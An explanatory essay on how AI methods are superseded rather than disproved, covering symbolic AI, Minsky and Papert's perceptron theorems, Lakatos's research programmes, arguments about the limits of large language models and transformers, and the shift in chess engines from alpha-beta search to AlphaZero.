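# When AI methods are superseded rather than disproved, and what that suggests about large language models

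## What is the difference between superseding an AI method and disproving it?

AI has changed its leading method several times since the 1950s, and the older methods did not all lose the lead in the same way. Examples from older sciences show the difference between disproving a theory and superseding it. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. But metals gain weight when they burn because they combine with oxygen, and chemists abandoned phlogiston because no such substance exists. Einstein's relativity superseded Newton's mechanics as the deepest account of motion and gravity, but engineers still use Newton's equations where speeds are far below that of light and gravity is weak.

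An AI method is superseded when improving it no longer produces most of its field's progress. It may still work, and people may still use it. A method is disproved when a proof or an experiment shows that, under stated conditions, it cannot do what its advocates claimed. The conditions matter because a proof of impossibility usually covers one exact design and may not apply after a small change to that design.

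### Symbolic and neural AI

According to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, two camps in the early 1950s disagreed about what a computer could be. One saw it as a machine for manipulating symbols, and the other saw it as a medium for modelling the brain.

A symbolic method applies stated rules to explicit symbols. An early example is the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed in 1956. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018), it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It found its proofs by search, examining many possible sequences of steps before choosing one. The possibilities multiply fast, so search programs need short cuts. Game-playing programs use an evaluation function, which scores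 a position so that search can stop before the end of the game. Expert systems, which came later, apply a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules. *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Zhang, 2022) describes two from Stanford: DENDRAL, begun in 1965, for chemistry, and MYCIN, for choosing drugs to treat blood infections.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by the weights, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function. Nobody writes rules for the network; training adjusts the weights until example inputs produce the wanted outputs. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described such units in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt developed a learning version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Funding largely stopped after a famous critique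 in 1969. Interest returned in the 1980s, helped by backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Zhang dates another lull to the 1990s and another return, under the name deep learning, to 2006.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks. The first and broadest stage, called pretraining, uses a very large body of writing. The further training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and those that lead to reward become more likely. That idea is older than the field's name. Zhang finds it in Alan Turing's essay on machine intelligence, which proposed teaching a machine by reward and punishment.

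### What "failed" can mean

People who call an AI method a failure may mean one of three things. They may mean that a theorem limits it, as when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a one-layer perceptron cannot compute some simple functions. They may mean that it missed a result its supporters promised. Or they may mean that it was superseded: a rival improved faster and drew away researchers and money, though the old method still works as well as before. Only a theorem or an equally conclusive experiment disproves anything, and only under the conditions it covers. A missed promise is weaker evidence, because more time or a better version might still deliver the result.

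These meanings are easy to confuse. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) declared that the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules had failed, but he granted that nobody had proved this kind of AI impossible. Much of his evidence was the failure of a forecast Minsky made in the late 1960s, that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Programs for understanding children's stories then broke down because they lacked a four-year-old's common sense, and by 1982 Minsky was calling the problem one of the hardest that science had ever taken on.

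The rest of Dreyfus's evidence was the rise of a rival, neural networks. When neural-network researchers published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986, it had 6,000 back orders on the first day, and frustrated symbolic researchers began to change sides. Book orders are decent evidence of where a field is going, but not of what rules can do. Dreyfus nevertheless concluded of symbolic AI that there was "no reason to think it could ever succeed". That conclusion depended on a further argument that common sense is mostly know-how, bound up with bodies and interests, and that nobody can write it all down as facts. This argument may be right, but it is philosophical. As of 1992, symbolic AI was behind on its promises and losing researchers to a rival, but nobody had disproved it.

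### The method and the claim about the method

The distinction is hard to draw partly because "symbolic AI" refers to both a set of procedures and a belief about them. A method is a procedure that does a job, such as proving theorems. A research programme usually adds a claim about its method, for instance that the procedure is enough for intelligence. That claim can be disproved even if the method still does its job.

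Newell and Simon stated the claim for symbolic AI as a precise hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system, in their sense, is a physical machine that combines patterns into expressions and has processes to create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a procedure that the machine carries out. "Sufficient" means that a suitable machine of this kind could be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out to be such a system.

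*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) shows that some of the evidence for the hypothesis, which holds that symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, has held up better than the rest. The case for sufficiency was that symbol systems can in principle carry out any computation, and that the symbolic programs of the day were doing well. The case for necessity was that human beings seemed to be symbol systems, and that no other approach came close. Deep learning undercut the second argument in each case. Sufficiency now rests mainly on the universality of symbol systems, which is weak support. A symbol system can run a neural network, as any digital computer can, but this hardly shows that symbols are a good way to build a mind. Rosenbloom also argues that if a mind must do statistical and symbolic processing on the same time scale,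 building the statistical processing out of symbols will be too slow.

None of this uncovered a fault in a theorem prover, and the 38 proofs are still valid. But the hypothesis was partly a comparison with alternatives. Newell and Simon had themselves offered the absence of competing hypotheses as the main evidence for it, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes. When a successful competitor superseded the method, it therefore weakened the hypothesis without changing what the method could do.

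Rosenbloom responds by widening the notion of a symbol so that symbols may carry numbers. The units of a neural network then count as symbols, and networks become "hybrid symbol systems" whose successes support a revised hypothesis instead of threatening the old one. Whether that is progress or a change of vocabulary depends on how one judges a research programme that is revised under pressure.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

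The best-known standard for such judgements comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) that we should judge a series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories share a hard core that researchers have decided not to give up, surrounded by a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. For example, if a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation, proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on the first one, and builds a telescope to look for it. If the telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of dust hides the planet, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud.

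This can sound like stubbornness, and Lakatos needed a test for when it is. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something the previous one did not, and at least some of those predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its revisions only explain away problems after they arise, if its new predictions keep failing, or if it redescribes an old counterexample without adding content. To pass this test, Rosenbloom's hypothesis would have to predict something about future systems that other views do not. He presents it as a generalisation from past successes, so whether it passes is an open question.

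Lakatos distinguished refuting a theory from eliminating it. Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's theory for decades, but physicists kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos also held that physicists knew of evidence against both theories when Einstein's superseded Newton's. If he is right, scientists rarely abandon an idea because of a contrary result unless they also have a better idea to replace it.

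A defeat can also be reversed. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements disagreed, his followers blamed impure samples, and in 1860 Jean Stas, after long work on the idea, pronounced it baseless. Half a century later, physicists in Ernest Rutherford's school who were working on something else found that atoms of different weight can behave identically in every chemical reaction, so chemical purification could never have separated them. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a good reason to eliminate Prout's programme.

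Lakatos's student Peter Urbach also misjudged a research programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged in 1974 that the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ scores was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn documented large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

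Neural networks are AI's clearest comeback. Chauvet sees a thirty-year cycle of dramatic success, philosophical criticism and then difficulty, with turning points around 1958, 1988 and 2018. Three turning points are weak evidence of a cycle, and instead of stalling after 2018, the field saw the rise of LLMs.

The standard needs adapting for engineering because a method, unlike a theory of gravitation, doesn't predict natural events. The nearest equivalent is probably success on a kind of task that the designers had not prepared the method for. Dreyfus called symbolic AI a degenerating programme, but his version of Lakatos leaves out new predictions. In his account, a programme degenerates when its techniques fail on important problems and researchers leave for a better alternative. That is easier to observe in AI, but it treats a programme's popularity as a measure of its merit.

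Calling a method superseded describes where progress comes from at present, and someone who keeps working on the method need not be making a mistake. In Lakatos's terms, it is appraisal and not advice. He drew this distinction in reply to the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who had argued that if scientists must quit research programmes that are judged to be failing, they will abandon some that would have recovered, and that if the judgment has no bearing on what they should do, it is pointless.

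Lakatos was attacking Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which a single paradigm, or shared way of doing research, normally dominates a science until a crisis overturns it. Lakatos thought this account turned scientific change into mob psychology, and he held that several research programmes usually compete at once. Kuhn thought Lakatos had restated Kuhn's view in different words. AI looks more like Lakatos's picture of competition, since symbolic and neural research have overlapped from the start, even when one of them had most of the funding.

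### Measuring what an old method still contributes

Whether an old method still matters inside a newer system is something one can often measure. Ablation means removing one component from a system, retuning the rest and measuring what is lost. Newell borrowed the word from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, because engineers who had built every part of a system still could not tell how much each part contributed. Cohen and Howe (1988), in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, complained more generally that the field was wasting its chances to learn from the costly systems it built. For a system S with a component c:

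value of c = V(S) − V(S without c, retuned)

V is whatever score matters for the job, such as the share of test problems solved. Both methods are given the same test and the same computing budget.

The retuning is essential because the other parts of a program may have settings chosen to suit the component being removed. In an invented example, a program proves 80 of 100 test theorems with the help of a hand-written rule of thumb, and 50 when the rule is deleted and nothing else changes. Once the builders adjust the remaining settings, the program proves 74, so the rule added 6 theorems, not 30. Redundancy can cause the opposite error, making a component look less important than it is. If two components do nearly the same job, removing either one has little effect, although removing both would severely damage performance.

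Researchers must also decide whether to remove the old method from the finished system or from its training. Dreyfus remarked that a cyclist who learned with training wheels is not still riding on invisible ones. The cyclist has no wheels left to remove, but teaching a second learner without them might show that they mattered a great deal. So if an old method produced the examples from which a new system learned, the fair test is to train the system again without those examples.

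A method that has left only a historical trace passes neither test. McCulloch and Pitts described their networks in the notation of propositional logic, and that fact is an important part of the history of neural networks, but present-day networks contain no such notation to remove. If descent alone counted as survival, no method with successors could ever disappear. Continued use is a better but imperfect sign of survival, since a firm may keep an old program only because replacing it is expensive.

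A method that has lost the lead can meet any of these fates:

- Working component: the newer system runs the old method as one of its parts and performs worse without it, as the chess engine Stockfish does with search.
- Source of training data or prior knowledge: the old method supplies examples for the newer system to learn from, or shapes what that system assumes before it has any experience of its own.
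- Checker: the old method tests the newer system's output and catches errors.
- Interface: the old method translates between people and another component that does the reasoning or planning.
- Niche tool: people go on using the old method by itself for some narrow job that it does well.
- Revival: after a period of neglect, improving the method again produces much of the field's progress, often because something around it has changed.
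- Disappearance: nobody uses the method, and no current system would get worse without it.

A method can have several of these fates at once, or one after another. According to Chauvet, symbolic researchers in the 1970s had almost undisputed control of the field's funding, journals and graduate programmes. An observer at that time might reasonably have expected neural networks to disappear.

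## Has any AI method been disproved?

At least one AI method has been disproved in a narrow sense. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that one kind of neural network cannot do certain simple tasks, and their central theorems still hold. Many people then wrongly took the book to have disproved neural networks in general. Critics of large language models have since made similar arguments, some of which are theorems and others closer to guesses.

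### The theorems about perceptrons

In a 1957 report that Chauvet quotes, Frank Rosenblatt expected machines like the perceptron eventually to form concepts, translate languages and collate military intelligence.

The version of the perceptron that Minsky and Papert analysed takes as input a retina, a grid of points that are each on or off. Each of a set of fixed detectors computes a 1 or 0 from some of the points. A single output unit fires if the weighted sum of these numbers exceeds a threshold. Learning adjusts only the weights and the threshold.

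The smallest job that defeats such a unit is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the unit receives the inputs x₁ and x₂ directly and fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. To compute XOR it must meet four conditions:

- Both inputs off, so it stays silent: t ≥ 0.
- Only x₁ on, so it fires: w₁ > t.
- Only x₂ on, so it fires: w₂ > t.
- Both inputs on, so it stays silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

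Adding the conditions on w₁ and w₂ gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no weights satisfy all the conditions, and no training procedure can find any that do.

The XOR limitation was already known by 1969. The harder results in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* concern large retinas and depend on how many points a single detector takes as input. Minsky and Papert called the largest number of points connected to any one detector the order of the perceptron. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity (whether the number of active points is odd) only if at least one detector is connected to the entire retina.

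The proof uses symmetry. Suppose that no detector depends on more than k of the N points. Parity does not depend on where the active points are, so the machine's output is still correct after averaging the machine over every rearrangement of the retina. The total then depends only on t, the number of active points, and is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. For the output to be correct, the total must be above the threshold for every odd t and at or below it for every even t, so it must cross the threshold N times as t goes from 0 to N. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k is at least N.

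According to Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Rosenblatt's Mark I had a retina of 400 points and 512 detectors, each with at most 40 connections. To compute parity, it would have needed a detector connected to all 400 points.

The machine also fails to recognize connectedness, which means that all the parts of a figure join up, for a related reason. Minsky and Papert imagined a long figure whose ends are so far apart that no detector covers both. The unaltered figure is in separate pieces. Altering either end alone joins the pieces, but altering both ends separates them again. Let s be the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold for the unaltered figure, and let a and b be the amounts that the left and right alterations add. Correct answers require s ≤ 0, s + a > 0 and s + b > 0. Then a and b must both be positive, which makes s + a + b positive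 too, so the machine wrongly classifies the doubly altered figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

All this assumes that detectors are local. A detector that took input from the whole retina could compute connectedness by itself, and Minsky and Papert knew it: "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory". They thought the restriction was fair because the perceptron's appeal was that it combined many small pieces of evidence. They also gave practical reasons to doubt perceptrons. For some patterns, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina, and the learning time can grow that fast too. An ordinary serial computer can test connectedness with very little memory.

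This is a disproof, because a perceptron whose detectors each take input from a limited number of points provably cannot compute parity or connectedness on retinas of every size.

### How a conjecture became a verdict

A network can compute XOR with one extra unit. Both inputs have a weight of 1 into the output unit, which has a threshold of 0.5. The extra unit is a hidden unit, which sits between input and output. It fires only when both inputs are on, and it contributes −2 to the output unit. The output unit therefore fires when one input is on, because the total is 1, but not when both are on, because the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

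As Olazaran documents, researchers in the early 1960s knew that hidden units would help but lacked a way to train them. A convergence theorem guaranteed that the single-layer machine's learning rule would find suitable weights if any existed. Researchers had nothing comparable for networks with several layers of adjustable weights.

Minsky and Papert discussed those networks in a few sentences near the end of the book. They reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem. The theorems in *Perceptrons* were therefore about single-layer perceptrons, while its view of multilayer networks was a guess. A set of university course notes, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, lists ways that readers confused the two. For example, people came to believe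 that neural networks cannot compute XOR, though the book had proved this only for single-layer perceptrons.

Neural-network researchers objected to Minsky and Papert's book at the time. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, so a model of human perception need not either. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated a "temporary handhold" as the final structure. Bernard Widrow, who had built learning networks at Stanford, later told Olazaran that the book was good mathematics about a machine his group had already moved beyond. Block's reply about parity is a good answer if the goal is to imitate human sight, but not if it is to build a useful machine. Widrow's group had not found a satisfactory way to train its more complicated networks, which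 weakens his objection.

These replies had little effect, partly because few people were left to make them. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost the funding for its neural-network project in 1966 and turned to Shakey, a mobile robot that used symbolic planning. Widrow was applying his learning rule to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt carried on, but his main backer, the US Office of Naval Research, typically granted $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who handled such funding at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was failing to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

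This chronology makes it hard to believe that the theorems ended neural network research. Olazaran calls the book the "last push", though he adds that its main arguments had circulated since the mid-1960s and had already done some damage. In the official story, the proofs showed that neural networks had to be abandoned. Olazaran's later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), attributes that story to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own money and authority.

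His evidence for this is good but biased. He interviewed many of the participants in 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again and their early supporters had good reason to feel vindicated. He also works from a school of sociology that treats one side's technical superiority as a result of winning a controversy, never as its cause. That leads him to write that nothing in Minsky and Papert's critique was intrinsically compelling. But the parity theorem is compelling to anyone who follows the proof. Researchers could reasonably dispute whether parity mattered and whether the result had any bearing on networks with more layers. Papert (1988) didn't accept the standard story either, and described it as a romantic tale with fairytale resonances in which he had a part to play.

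The recovery came in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden units. One obstacle had been that a threshold unit, which jumps from 0 to 1, gives the same output after most small changes to its weights, so a learning program has no sign of whether a change was in the right direction. The three researchers used units whose output rises smoothly. A slight change to a weight then slightly changes the final error, and the program can trace that effect backwards through the layers. Their test problems included XOR and parity.

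Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems remain true, but their conjecture that the multilayer extension was sterile turned out to be false. Backpropagation worked often enough for people to use it, although it can settle on weights that are not the best ones and has no general guarantee of success. It did not supply the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought might be found.

### Broken promises and bad business

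Symbolic AI never met an equivalent of the parity theorem. Its two famous setbacks rested on other kinds of evidence.

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He compared what researchers had achieved with what they had promised, and found the results disappointing. His main technical point was that a program that does well on a toy problem can be hopeless on a realistic one, because the possibilities it has to search multiply. He called this the combinatorial explosion. Chauvet credits the review with starting the AI winter, and Olazaran connects it with cuts to robotics funding in the 1970s.

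The combinatorial explosion is a mathematical fact about exhaustive search. It does not limit a search that has good rules for ignoring most of the possibilities, and it does not show how good such rules might become. Lighthill's review was serious evidence about the programs of 1973, but its forecast about search was an informed opinion from an outsider.

Expert systems failed commercially after a boom in the 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation, for instance, used one called XCON to work out which components each computer order required. The system was useful, but specialists had to keep rewriting its rules as the products changed. Many companies found that writing and maintaining thousands of rules cost more than they expected, and that the systems failed abruptly on cases the rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs also collapsed,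 because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work.

This evidence about costs and sales counts heavily against the hope of building general intelligence by adding more rules, since maintenance costs grow with the number of rules. It doesn't show that a rule-based program gives wrong answers in a narrow and stable field, and rule engines descended from expert systems are still in use.

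### Do errors doom language models?

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it chooses each token in the light of those before it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued that models of this kind are "doomed". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

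P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making an answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance of being correct. Half of answers are already wrong at 69 tokens. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

The algebra is right, but e is a free parameter. For a 90 per cent chance of getting 1,000 tokens right, a model needs an error rate of about one token in 9,500, and the argument does not rule out reaching that rate, or a lower one, through better training. If e halves, the length at which a model succeeds half the time roughly doubles. Proving that the models are doomed would require showing that e cannot fall below some level. If the error rate is constant, measurements would show that a model that succeeds half the time at one length succeeds a quarter of the time at twice that length. But finding this pattern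 in one model would not show whether the next model has a lower rate.

The assumption of a single constant error rate is also doubtful. Many tokens in an answer are nearly forced by grammar or by earlier tokens, and a few involve a real decision. If only ten of the 1,000 tokens are decisions, each with a 1 per cent risk of error, the whole answer is right about 90 per cent of the time. Errors can also cluster by question. A model that never errs on half of its questions and errs on 2 per cent of tokens in the other half still has an average error rate of 1 per cent, but it gets about half of its 1,000-token answers right, instead of one in 23,000.

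Recovery matters even more. If "correct" means that every single token is free of error, a mistake is permanent by definition. But people usually care whether the final answer is right, and a mistake that the model notices and corrects does no lasting harm to that. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each later token. Over a long answer, the chance that it is on track at the end settles at:

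r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is about 91 per cent, whether the answer is 1,000 tokens long or 100,000. LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero. It could be defended by counting every self-corrected answer as part of the correct set from the beginning, but e would then mean the rate of mistakes that the model never repairs, rather than the rate of all its mistakes. Nobody can determine that rate from how often the model writes something false.

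An outside check has a similar effect. If the 1,000 tokens are divided into 20 passages of 50 and e = 0.01, each passage is right about 61 per cent of the time. If a reliable checker rejects the bad passages and the model rewrites them, each passage takes about 1.65 attempts on average. A task that was almost hopeless can then be completed correctly with around 1,650 tokens, 65 per cent more than before. This depends entirely on the checker. Running a program against good tests comes fairly close to the ideal, but nobody has a reliable checker for a biography or a legal opinion.

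LeCun had some evidence for his argument when he gave the lecture. His slides refer to 2023 work by Dziri and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 did worse on problems whose solutions require longer chains of dependent steps, as one would expect if errors accumulate. But this finding concerned one generation of models, and developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning and revise them. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this as an example of a supposed limit that researchers got around. According to the page, people used to object that LLMs think in a single pass, and now models review and extend their own reasoning. The page gives no measurements, so it is a weak source for how much this helps, but it does identify the assumption that failed, which is that a model cannot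 revise what it has written.

LeCun could answer that such systems *are* a major redesign. But a language model that rereads its work seems a modest change compared with his own proposed replacement, which would plan its actions using a learned model of the world. And if any successful change counts as a major redesign, no result could disprove his claim.

### What a transformer can compute

LeCun's slides also contain a more precise complaint, that an LLM performs a fixed number of computational steps between input and output, and there are theorems about this limit. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, neural networks in which each layer lets every position in the text draw on information from earlier positions. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a longer input adds more computation in parallel but no more sequential steps before the model produces its next token.

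Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that a transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of threshold units can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The units are similar to the perceptron's output unit. Stacked in layers, they can easily compute parity, but the theorem rules out harder problems, such as tracking the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles. It also rules out deciding whether one point can be reached from another in a network of one-way links, a problem similar to the connectedness problem of 1969.

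The result assumes that the model stores numbers with limited precision, which real models do. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a large enough transformer may handle every input it gets in practice. The conclusion that a transformer limited to TC⁰ cannot track the cups relies on a conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than certain other classes. Most specialists believe this conjecture, but nobody has proved it, whereas the parity theorem for perceptrons does not depend on any conjecture.

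Merrill and Sabharwal then ask what happens if the transformer may write intermediate tokens before it answers. Practitioners call this a chain of thought or a scratchpad. Each token that the model writes becomes part of its input for the next step, so the text serves as a memory and the model gets to compute in sequence. The gain depends on how many tokens it may write for an input of length n:

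| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need an amount of memory proportional to log n; the paper identifies no problem on which these tokens help |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, including the cups, and at most the so-called context-sensitive languages |
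| Up to some power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by a power of n |

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that extra tokens add power by showing how to set a transformer's weights so that it imitates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, at one machine step per token. The difficult part is memory, because to read a cell of the machine's tape, the transformer has to find where in its own text it last wrote to that cell. To make this possible, they turn each number x into a short list of numbers, φ(x), whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the products gives exactly 1 when the original numbers are equal, and less than 1 otherwise. The attention mechanism picks out earlier positions by comparing such lists, so it can look up the matching position.

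Real LLMs do not have these weights. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered architecture, and it shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for the required number of steps is probably impractical for many problems. Their theorem shows that the computation is possible in principle, but it is a poor guide to what any particular model will do.

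Their result also conflicts with the compounding-error formula, in which every additional token is another chance to fail and a short answer is therefore always safer than a long one. In the cups problem, a transformer that answers immediately must fail once the series of shuffles is long enough (if the conjecture holds), while one that writes down the order after each shuffle can succeed. Both effects are presumably real, and which is larger will depend on the task and on how well the model copies from its own notes.

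The case of transformers closely resembles that of the perceptron. In both, somebody proved a limit on a restricted machine, and an addition removed it, a hidden layer for the perceptron and intermediate tokens for the transformer. The timing was very different. Researchers knew about hidden units in the early 1960s but had no widely successful way to train them until 1986. With transformers, people were already using scratchpads in 2021, two years before Merrill and Sabharwal explained in general terms why they help, so nobody had the time, or much reason, to abandon LLMs because of what they can't do in a single pass.

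### What a real disproof would take

Disproving a method requires first defining it. Minsky and Papert defined the perceptron carefully, and their theorems have lasted because of it. But researchers could add a layer, so that the theorems no longer applied, and still call their machines neural networks. Anyone who sets out to disprove "LLMs" must also choose between a narrow definition and a broad one. Claims about what an LLM can do in a single pass can be proved, given the usual conjectures, but few people now care about them. It would matter much more to prove a claim about every system that contains an LLM. Such a system can include a calculator, a search program or a proof checker, though, and it is hard to see what theorem could cover them all.

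The equivalence with P makes it hard to disprove a transformer that writes intermediate tokens by showing what it cannot compute in principle. A disproof is more likely to concern learning or the amount of computation required. A critic might prove that training on text, followed by reinforcement learning, cannot bring the error on some task below a certain level without an impractical amount of data. Richard Sutton's objection that LLMs do not learn from their own experience is also about learning, though it is an argument and not a theorem. A critic might also show that a task requires so many intermediate tokens that a rival method will always need far less computation.

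An experiment could also disprove a method, but one model's failure is not enough. Merrill and Sabharwal mention sequential reasoning problems that ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed to solve in 2023, but those failures could reflect a limit of the method or only of two early products. A convincing experiment would have to vary the model's size, the amount and kind of training, and the number of tokens it may write, and find an error rate that none of these changes reduces. It would also have to show a rival method succeeding at the same task with similar resources, because otherwise the failure may be due to the task rather than the method.

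Minsky and Papert found little reassurance in the perceptron convergence theorem, since a machine with finitely many settings could eventually find the right one by trying them all. They thought the important question was how much faster a perceptron learned than this exhaustive search.

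## What did chess engines keep when neural networks arrived?

The strongest chess programs kept their search but replaced their hand-written evaluation function with a neural network. The network scores positions, and the program still looks ahead with a method that dates from the 1950s. Chess is useful for studying such a change because two versions of a program can play each other tens of thousands of times, which shows quite precisely how much a new part affects playing strength.

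The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 per cent, 20 points means 53 per cent, and 2 points means 50.3 per cent.

### Alpha-beta search and the hand-written score

A classical chess engine combines search with an evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe both parts of Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, as it stood when it won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Its evaluation function measured features of a position, such as the material on each side, the freedom of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the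 kings. Each feature φᵢ had a weight wᵢ, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The score was the weighted sum:

v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

For example, an engine might score a position at +2.3 because White is a knight ahead (+3) but has an exposed king (−0.5) and weak pawns (−0.2). A perceptron's output unit adds up the signals from its detectors in the same way.

The sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If a queen has just taken a defended pawn, the formula counts the extra pawn but not the coming loss of the queen. The engine therefore plays out such captures before it applies the formula, a step programmers call quiescence search.

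The main search assumes that White will choose the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest, a rule known as minimax. Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. Suppose that White can play A or B, and that the engine looks one reply ahead:

- After A, Black's two replies lead to scores of +3 and +5. Black will choose +3, so A is worth +3 to White.
- After B, the first reply that the engine examines leads to +1. Black can hold White to +1 or less, so B is worse than A.

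The engine can now drop B without searching Black's other replies, because White would choose A whether another reply led to −9 or +9. In a deeper search, the engine keeps track of alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the score Black can already hold White to. It stops searching a position once the moves examined so far rule out a value between alpha and beta.

The saving depends on the order in which the engine tries the moves. If it had started with B, it could have skipped nothing. With b legal moves in every position and a search d moves deep, a full search scores b^d final positions. With the best possible ordering, alpha-beta needs only:

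b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For 30 legal moves and a depth of four, the formula gives 1,799 positions instead of 810,000. An engine that usually tries the best move first can therefore search about twice as deep with the same effort. This postpones but does not eliminate the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described in 1973.

Engines also take shortcuts that can go wrong. In null-move pruning, the engine tests what happens if a player skips a turn. If that player's position is still too good for the opponent to allow, the engine stops searching that line, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good as skipping. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every available move makes the player's position worse.

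IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a very similar design and ran on purpose-built chips.

### AlphaZero replaced both parts

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 as a more general version of its Go program AlphaGo Zero, used neither alpha-beta search nor a hand-written evaluation function. For each position s, its neural network f produces two outputs:

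(p, v) = f(s)

Here p gives each legal move a probability, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both. It runs many simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network scores that position, and the program averages the score into its record for every move along the line. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of:

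Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average score so far, P is the probability the network assigned to it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.20, P = 0.5 and n = 60 gets 0.28. A less explored move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.3 and n = 9 gets 0.40, so the next simulation tries that one, although its average is lower. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the average score matters more. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move it has visited most.

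The search also taught the network. AlphaZero started from random play, with no knowledge of chess except the rules, and played against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce this error (plus a small penalty on large weights):

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

Here z is the result of the game, and πₐ is the probability that the search gave to move a. The network therefore learned to predict immediately what the search had computed by simulation, and better predictions then improved the next searches.

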